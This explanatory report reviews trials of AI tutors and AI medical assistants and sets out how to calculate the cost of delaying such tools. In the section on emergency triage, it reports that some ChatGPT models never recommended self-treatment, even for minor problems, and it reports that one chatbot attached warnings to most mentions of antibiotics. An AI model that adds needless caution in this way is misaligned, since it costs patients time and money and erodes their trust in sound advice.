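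Only one of these trials compares AI directly with human tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on questions modelled on the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. The students then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which is one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27.

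Students with AI tutors improved by 0.6 points less than students with human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues call the two equivalent, but their definition allowed a shortfall of up to 4 points, about two-thirds of the whole benefit of AI tutoring. The confidence interval makes a shortfall of more than 2.2 points unlikely, so the result is better than their definition required. They showed equivalence for the maths questions but not for the verbal ones. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents per session, while a human tutor typically costs $75 an hour.

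StudentBench is good evidence that AI can teach a willing adult for an hour. It is weaker evidence about schools, partly because the researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching browser tabs, and teachers have to teach pupils who behave that way too.

### When AI does the work

Two of the researchers on the 19-university trial, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had earlier helped produce the best-known evidence that AI can harm learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand high-school pupils. The experiment took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT-4 in a form much like ordinary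 ChatGPT, and a third with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

During practice, pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, those who had used unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. They had relied on it to get through the practice problems without learning to solve them alone. The hint-giving version largely avoided this drop, but its users no longer had a lead. Marks on practice work therefore overstated how much pupils had learned with either tool.

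Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. They gave 211 students at an American college 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 0.28 SD higher than the other students. A week later it was still 0.21 SD ahead, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

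Some students broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the later test, so cheating on that test cannot explain the gain that remained by then.

How students used AI probably explains some of the difference between this result and the Turkish one. Most of Contractor and Reyes's AI users asked it to explain things, and they kept some of their advantage a week later. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays at first, but their advantage had gone by the second essay, which everyone wrote without AI. Fewer than ten students used AI only in this way, so that comparison is weak on its own. The Turkish experiment, which had far more pupils and assigned the versions of its tutor at random, supports it. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the hint-giving version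 left pupils 0.18 SD ahead of those with unrestricted GPT-4.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Learners | Length | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues | 1,328 secondary pupils, Nigeria | 6 weeks | No extra lessons | 0.31 SD overall, 0.23 SD in English |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 secondary pupils, Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.258 SD |
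| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial pupils in 18 schools, Tennessee | 2 school years | Remedial lessons, often with other software | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students, 19 universities | Full terms | The same kinds of course without the new tools | 0.32 SD |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 students | 1 hour | Unrelated videos, or a human tutor | 6 points over videos, level with human tutors |
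| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils, Turkey | 4 sessions | Textbooks and notes | 17% lower with unrestricted GPT-4, little loss with hints |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 college students | 35 minutes | The web without AI | 0.28 SD at once, 0.21 SD a week later |

The length of a trial is unlikely to explain much of the difference in effects by itself. Short trials might find larger effects because the tool is new and pupils have had little time to forget or lose interest, but the university trial lasted full terms and found one of the largest effects. A review of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in results by length of study or type of test. The trials also differ in so many other ways that comparing them can only suggest causes.

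The teacher's role looks more important. In Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the 19 universities, teachers built AI into their courses. Pupils in the Sierra Leone trial talked to Gemini because the lesson required it, whereas pupils in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help, usually just after getting something wrong, when many children would rather move on. The Sierra Leone team considers the teachers' work essential to the result. Because of that work, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from Gemini and how much from well-planned lessons in which pupils worked in pairs.

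An AI tutor can't help pupils who don't use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two Stanford trials of an AI reading platform with 355 primary-school children. The control group was supposed to use the platform alone in at least two half-hour sessions a week, but 39% of them in one district and 47% in the other never opened it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the provider recommends at least 30. Other children had a human helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The helpers raised use by one minute a week in one district and four in the other, but reading scores did not improve. Weaker pupils were the least likely to use the platform at all.

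Low use reduces the average effect on everyone offered a tutor, even if those who use it learn a lot. The Stanford trials do not measure the effect of the platform itself, because every child had access to it.

The measured gain also depends on the test. The Nigerian gain was 0.31 SD on the researchers' own test but 0.21 SD on the broader school exam, for the same pupils and course. Oreopoulos and Low used a general maths test that the district gives to everyone, and a large effect is harder to achieve on a test like that.

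The comparison groups also had very different alternatives. Pupils in Nigeria who lost the draw got no extra teaching, whereas many in Tennessee had small classes and good software. The same tutor would show a larger benefit in the Nigerian trial because pupils there had less without it. The difference in benefit is real, not a flaw in the trials, but it means the Nigerian figure cannot be applied to Tennessee.

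### What a year without a tutor would cost

A pupil whose school already has practice software would probably miss a gain of between zero and 0.08 SD by going a year without an AI tutor. The upper figure is the second-year result from Tennessee, and it is a high estimate because the exercises may account for nearly all of that gain.

A pupil in a poorly staffed school could lose more, perhaps 0.25 SD, if her teacher would have built the tutor into lessons as teachers did in Sierra Leone. This estimate assumes that the gain from eight weeks would last until the end of the year and that the remaining weeks would add nothing. The loss would be smaller if pupils forgot some of what they learned, and larger if they kept improving. No trial has followed pupils in such schools for a full year.

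A reasonable range for a typical pupil is therefore 0 to 0.25 SD, or at most about 4 points on a test with an SD of 15 points. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19 SD. But most schools would give teachers less support than researchers do, and many pupils would hardly use the tutor, so the typical loss from delay is probably in the lower half of the range. If the delayed tool were a chatbot that just gave pupils answers, they might even learn more without it.

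Better models could raise these figures. The Nigerian and Turkish pupils used GPT-4, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and a newer tutor would probably explain things better and make fewer mistakes. It is less clear whether pupils would ask it more questions. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

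The girl who stopped following her lessons at fractions may also lose less from a delay than her classmates. If she is one standard deviation (SD) below average and the Sierra Leone estimates apply to her, she would score about 0.06 SD lower, or one point on that test, after a year without the tutor than after a year with it, while a classmate one SD above average would score about seven points lower.

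## What do patients gain from AI medical assistants?

The man with the three-week cough could encounter medical AI in several forms. A nurse at his health post might use a tool that checks her diagnosis, or he might describe the cough to a chatbot himself. If he reached a hospital, software might read his chest X-ray. The evidence is strongest for software that reads scans. Tools that check clinicians' work have improved medical notes but have not clearly improved patients' health. In a large British trial, members of the public who asked chatbots for advice did no better than those who looked things up in their usual way.

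### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. In 2025 Penda gave some clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes as they type and shows a coloured signal. Green means it found no problem, and yellow means it has advice they can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning they must read before continuing, for instance that the antibiotic they just prescribed is unnecessary. They still make every decision. The tool ran on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o.

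*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

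Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits in which their notes first triggered a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

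*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda's clinics, which ran between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had an illness that the clinical officer had missed.

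A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they approved of the diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 71% higher. But patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which at such low failure rates means about 23% fewer failures with AI.

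### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

AI looks slightly harmful in the raw percentages but helpful in the adjusted figure. This can happen because Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers, rather than patients, to the two groups, and the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At Penda's Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients in the trial saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the effect of AI.

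Suppose a tool prevents one failure in every 100 patients at each of two clinics, but most of the officers who have it work at the clinic with sicker patients.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics together | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

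The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful in the combined totals, an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes the problem, and the adjusted odds ratio approximates that comparison. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, although differences between individual clinical officers may also have contributed.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that the tool works. If AI Consult had no effect, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. They planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one remains quite possible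 and could still matter for a tool that costs four cents per patient.

### Why fewer errors on paper may not make patients healthier

Most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. If a child with a cold gets an unnecessary antibiotic, a reviewer will mark an error, but the child will probably be well within a week. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and says that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may have an effect on patients' outcomes so small that it is very hard to measure. The outcomes that matter most are also rare. Only 27 patients went to hospital and six died during the trial. Detecting a modest effect on events like these could require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

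Other errors cause harm only after follow-up has ended. A clinical officer who misses high blood pressure may contribute to a stroke ten years later, long after the trial's follow-up call at 14 days. In this trial, though, clinical officers with AI were no more likely than those without it to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it.

Patients also gain nothing from good advice if the clinician ignores it. The Kenyan panel examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult gave a red warning. It judged 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases and ignored it completely in almost a quarter. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28% of cases.

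The notes may also have improved more than the care did. A reviewer can check whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms in a note, but not whether the clinician missed a symptom. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, which they could revise after receiving comments from an AI model. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, and later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which came after the AI's comments.

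The health workers liked the advice and used it to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Outside doctors who saw only written notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests supported their view, because the revised plans did not catch significantly more cases of malaria, anaemia or urinary infection. The advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for the other two conditions.

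Abaluck and colleagues also found that the AI made nearly four recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers accepted about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the good ones. This is a problem for the common assurance that AI is safe in medicine as long as a human makes the final decision. The human has to be able to tell good advice from bad, which may be hardest for the people who most need advice.

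The Nigerian study has its own limits. The health workers saw many patients whom they would normally have referred to a doctor, and nobody's health depended on their plans. The model was o1-mini from September 2024, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. A better model might give better advice, but it would still have only the information the health worker typed. When the researchers gave the AI the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

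The first Kenyan study shows a similar pattern. Korom and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4.1, to rate the notes and found 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. Doctors who read the notes found 13% fewer, and patients reported no clear difference. Counting each error avoided in the notes as an injury avoided will therefore overstate what patients lose when such a tool is delayed.

Patients and clinics can also benefit in ways other than better health. A tool that saves a poor clinic money is worth having if it doesn't make anyone sicker. In the randomised trial, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which is more than the AI model cost to run. However, Agweyu and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, and it leaves out the cost of the records system and staff training.

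### When the public asks a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots on people with no clinician to help them. The team, based mainly at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one or two of ten invented medical situations, such as a student suddenly developing a terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for answers however they normally would, which for most meant searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

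When the researchers gave the chatbots the full description, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. These people did significantly worse than the control group, which named one 47% of the time, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do next, and all of them chose correctly only about 43% of the time.

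The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their score when they had the full description. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only some of the relevant details. Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, many participants failed to include it in their answer. A chatbot suggested about two conditions in a typical conversation, and only a third of all the suggestions were right, so users had to choose among them without the training to do it.

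Small changes in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in much the same way. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room.

The volunteers in the experiment were not ill. A man with real stomach pain knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to answer questions carefully, whereas a volunteer has to remember details from a page. That could make chatbots look worse than they are in practice. But real patients may be frightened, in pain or unable to read well, which could have the opposite effect. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how much it will help its users, but weaker evidence about how often sick people come to harm by asking one.

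### Can chatbots recognise an emergency?

The man with the cough needs to know whether to travel more than he needs the name of his disease. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York soon tested it on such decisions. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the cases that required an emergency department. In one case it noted early signs of respiratory failure in a patient with asthma and still advised waiting.

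Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the "more than half" figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about only four patient descriptions. Two were of a worsening asthma attack, and two were of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use it.

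Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. In every one of those supposed failures, the model told the patient to see someone the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the scorers counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now".

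The format can also push the result the other way. In a separate experiment with another description of asthma, three models chose the right letter no more than a quarter of the time, yet recommended emergency care every time they could answer in their own words. So 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the result isn't entirely reassuring, because same-day care may be too late for somebody whose breathing is about to fail.

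A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help much in spotting these mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 models on 112 descriptions of people with mental-health problems. The models underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, and each time they reported high confidence.

Chatbots can also be too cautious. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study of several generations of ChatGPT models, most of which never recommended self-treatment, even for problems that would clear up at home. The newer models were not necessarily better. In a city, a patient may lose an hour in a waiting room because of this caution. A patient in rural Ethiopia could lose two days' wages travelling to a doctor only to learn that he has a cold, and he might not go the next time a chatbot advises it.

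### Experiments with real patients

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a month-long experiment with real patients rather than invented cases. It covered more than 10,000 visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly chose which patients could use a chatbot before their appointment. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of patients who left with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

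Those are intention-to-treat effects, and only 17% of the patients who received the offer took it up. Among those who did, Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot cut prescriptions by 27 points. The chatbot's warnings may explain why. In the conversations, it attached one to nearly nine in ten mentions of antibiotics but almost always recommended tests without reservation. Chen and colleagues think the difference reflects AI companies' fear of lawsuits, since a harmful drug is more likely to get a company into trouble than an unnecessary blood test.

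It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Chinese doctors often prescribe too many antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. Patients with the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result is borderline, and some may have sought care elsewhere. They were also less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

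Other trials have measured how well AI prepares people for an appointment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 American adults who used a Google health app. Among those who used a chatbot that Google had designed for planning a visit, 74% felt well prepared, compared with 57% of those who used a plainer chatbot. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the trial shows that a chatbot's design matters, but not whether using one is better than making a list on paper. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that questioned Chinese patients before they saw a specialist. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as shorter consultations and better coordination. If a specialist can see more patients in a day, the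 benefit may go to people further back in the queue, whom a trial of individual patients would not usually follow.

### Would newer models do better?

In response to the Oxford trial, an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current models are significantly better at health questions and that the company has since retired the model Bean and colleagues tested. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The Star's reprint of the Times article, adds that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, according to OpenAI's own data.

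The objection applies to most of the trials in this field.

| Trial | Model | When the trial ran | When results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck and colleagues | o1-mini | January to May 2025 | January 2026 |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Before May 2025 | February 2026 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | November 2025 to May 2026 | 2026 |

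All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. AI companies now replace their models faster than researchers can recruit patients, follow them up and publish the results. Anyone who estimates what patients would lose from a delay in 2027 has to guess how far results from 2025 still apply.

The Oxford results suggest which problems better models could fix. When the old chatbots had all the facts, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could improve that result very little. They chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Follow-up questions should also help, because many users left out important symptoms. It is less obvious that a newer model would stop people from ignoring the right suggestion, although clearer answers with fewer wrong suggestions might. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots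 won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers reply that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

Google has tested a more advanced system in simulated appointments. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that talks to patients by video and can watch them move or breathe. Across 120 consultations with human or AI clinicians, the AI came close to primary-care doctors on the quality of its diagnoses and treatment plans, but the doctors were better overall. Junior doctors played the patients, and they would have known which symptoms mattered and how to describe them, which participants in the Oxford trial found difficult. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the chatbots scored better.

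To settle the disagreement, somebody would have to repeat the Oxford trial with current models and ordinary people, and nobody seems to have published such a trial yet. It is reasonable to expect newer chatbots to help people more than the old ones did, but nobody knows by how much.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence that AI helps patients comes from a much narrower tool. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to one with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.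 One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

Screening detected 80.5% of breast cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, which would mean finding about seven more cases at the screening visit for every 100 women with the disease. epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result in both groups, so false alarms did not increase. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which matters wherever they are scarce.

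Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever make the woman ill. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If AI catches dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer of these. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, or roughly 82 cases against 93.

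The trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure than having two radiologists read every scan. Headlines presented the gap of 11 cases as a proven reduction, but it could be due to chance. The trial has not yet shown that AI prevents deaths from breast cancer.

The Swedish trial had advantages that the chatbot trials lacked. The software did one job inside a service that already worked, and the women did not have to describe anything to it. Later diagnoses showed fairly clearly which readings had been wrong. The trial also enrolled about as many people as the Kenyan researchers say they would have needed to detect a modest effect on serious outcomes.

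The trial also took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the full results in January 2026. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the researchers say the results could justify bringing AI into screening programmes. Sweden now has solid evidence to consult before making AI a routine part of screening. If the benefit is real, women elsewhere went without it while the researchers collected that evidence. Without the trial, though, health services would have had little basis for knowing whether they could safely drop the second radiologist.

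### Patients who have no doctor

None of these studies directly measured what the man with the cough would lose from a delay. The Swedish AI was compared with two radiologists, and the Oxford chatbots were compared with web searches by adults in a rich country. The Chinese hospital patients were about to see a doctor anyway. Even in Kenya, the clinical officers worked for a private urban network with regular audits and good records, and Agweyu and colleagues think that AI Consult might do more good in places with weaker care.

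Trials are hardest to run where the need is greatest. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested a chatbot on 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, most of them in rural areas. The researchers had to give everyone the chatbot, partly because there were too few primary-care doctors to give a comparison group ordinary care. Half of the participants also got short video lessons on how to use it, so the trial measured the value of the lessons, not of the chatbot. Those who got the lessons came away with a better understanding of their health needs. In an earlier pilot, poor connections meant that only four of ten people in mountainous areas could finish a consultation, until the team redesigned the software to cope with weak signals.

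For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026), researchers in Rwanda collected questions from 101 community health workers and assessed how well AI models answered them. Their study is a sensible step before a trial, but it cannot show whether any patient recovered sooner.

AI may not help most where people have the least medical care. In the Nigerian study, health workers had far less training than doctors and made many mistakes, yet the AI's comments barely improved their plans, according to doctors who had seen the patients. A person with no clinician at all also has nobody to listen to his chest or test his sputum, and a chatbot can't supply the antibiotics for tuberculosis.

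A chatbot could persuade the man to make the journey sooner. If he would otherwise wait another two months, that advice might save his life and protect his family from infection, even if the chatbot never named the disease. None of the trials described here measured this benefit. To do so, researchers would have to offer a chatbot to some remote villages and not to others, then count how many people with tuberculosis started treatment and how soon.

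## How is the cost of a delay calculated?

The cost of a delay is the benefit forgone minus the harms avoided. The benefit forgone is the number of people an AI system would reach in a year, multiplied by the share who would use it, how much it would help each user compared with the baseline, the value of that help, and the length of the delay in years.

Suppose a health ministry postpones an AI assistant by six months. The assistant would be available to 2 million patients a year, and half of them would use it. It would save one user in 20 a wasted $10 trip to hospital. Over the half-year delay, the forgone benefit is 2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or $250,000. If the assistant would also have given bad advice that cost patients $50,000 in that time, the cost of delay is $200,000.

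The calculation multiplies its inputs together, so their errors multiply too. If the figures for reach, use, effect and value are each double the correct figure, the estimate will be 16 times what it should be.

If a trial reports an intention-to-treat effect, the step about use is unnecessary, because the effect already reflects how much participants used the tool. In the Sierra Leone trial, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for the full 12 hours, and *Teaching with Gemini* estimates that doing so raised a pupil's score by 0.380 SD. The average gain for all pupils in those classes, 0.258 SD, includes those who used it less, so multiplying it by 69% would count low use twice.

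### Why a delay moves benefits back

New tools spread gradually. Suppose clinics would use an AI assistant in 2 million visits in its first year and 10 million a year from the fourth year on. If the launch slips by a year and the tool then spreads at the same pace, it reaches each of these figures a year later.

| Millions of visits with AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
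| Released on time | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Released a year late | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost to the delay | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The losses add up to 10 million visits, which is one year's use at full adoption. The first year accounts for only 2 million of these, so counting that year alone would miss most of the loss. It would be even less accurate to assume that 10 million visits are lost every year from then on, because the clinics have caught up by year 5, though a patient who went without good advice in year 2 doesn't get it back.

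The same result holds for any adoption curve that levels off. Let B(t) be the benefit in year t after release, and let T be some distant year. By year T, an on-time release has given the sum of B from 0 to T, while a release D years late has given the sum from 0 to T − D. The difference is the sum of B over the last D years before T. If B has levelled off at its maximum before those years, the loss is D × B<sub>max</sub>, or the length of the delay times the yearly benefit at full adoption.

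The same calculation can be applied to forecasts for whole economies. According to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), AI will make economic output 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. If these gains arrived a year late, output in a typical year between 2035 and 2055 would be about 0.075% lower. The total loss through 2075 would be roughly 3.7% of one year's output. The forecast is based on limited data about AI's first effects, so its error could easily be larger than the effect of a year's delay.

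A delay loses fewer benefits if the tool spreads faster afterwards. If clinics spend the extra year buying tablets and training staff, they might use the assistant in 4 million visits in year 2 and 8 million in year 3, and reach 10 million in year 4 as they would have anyway. The loss then falls from 10 million visits to 3 million. The loss is also smaller if the later version is better. RAND, an American research institute, allowed for improvement over time when it modelled the lives lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. But the loss can also be larger than the formula implies. If the maker runs out of money while it waits and abandons the product, the benefits never arrive, instead of arriving a year late.

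### Ten million clinic visits

Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult, the tool that checks clinical officers' notes in Nairobi, prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 prevented to one caused. For a service that would handle 10 million visits a year at full adoption, a one-year delay would therefore mean:

- 50,000 extra treatment failures on the central estimate (10,000,000 × 0.005)
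- 130,000 extra failures at the favourable end of the range
- 10,000 fewer failures at the unfavourable end, where the delay does good

That range accounts only for chance variation in one trial, not for the possibility that the tool would work better or worse outside Penda's clinics.

A treatment failure, which can mean just a return visit with the same symptoms, is usually much less serious than a death. Health economists often compare outcomes using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good the person's health is. If each failure means one extra week of illness at half the patient's normal quality of life, it loses about 0.01 QALYs, and 50,000 failures lose about 480. Mistaking those failures for deaths that each lose 40 years of healthy life would give a total of 2 million QALYs.

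The delay saves some money too. At four cents a visit, the AI model would cost $400,000 a year to run, or $8 for each failure prevented. The records system and staff training would cost extra.

Suppose the ministry spends the year improving the tool, so that it prevents six failures per 1,000 patients instead of five. The improved tool prevents an extra 10,000 failures a year, so it takes five years at full adoption to make up for the 50,000 that the delay left unprevented. This counts in favour of the delay only if the developer couldn't have made the same improvement after release. Software is easy to update, so the developer often could have. The case for waiting is stronger when the improvement needs a trial that would be hard to run once every clinic had the tool.

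### A million pupils

The tutoring trials measured test scores, which economists can convert into future earnings. *The Effect of Raising School Quality on Earnings* (Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, 2025) finds that a gain of one standard deviation (SD) in test scores raises earnings by 15%. The Tennessee trial found a gain of about 0.06 SD per school year, which would be worth 0.9% of a pupil's lifetime earnings. The Sierra Leone gain of 0.258 SD would be worth 3.9%.

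Turning these percentages into money requires a figure for lifetime earnings. The table assumes that a pupil's future pay is worth $500,000 as a lump sum today in the United States and $30,000 in a poor country. It also assumes that a year with the tutor would give a pupil no more than the eight-week gain in Sierra Leone.

| One-year delay, 1 million pupils | Tennessee effect | Sierra Leone effect |
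|---|---|---|
| Test-score gain missed | 0.06 SD | 0.258 SD |
| Share of lifetime earnings lost | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| Loss per pupil | $4,500 | $1,160 |
| Total loss | $4.5 billion | $1.2 billion |

The smaller effect produces the larger loss in dollars because Americans earn so much more. Pupils in the poorer country lose about four times as large a share of their income, and they probably need the money more. Dollar totals are therefore a bad way to decide which country's children should get a tutor first.

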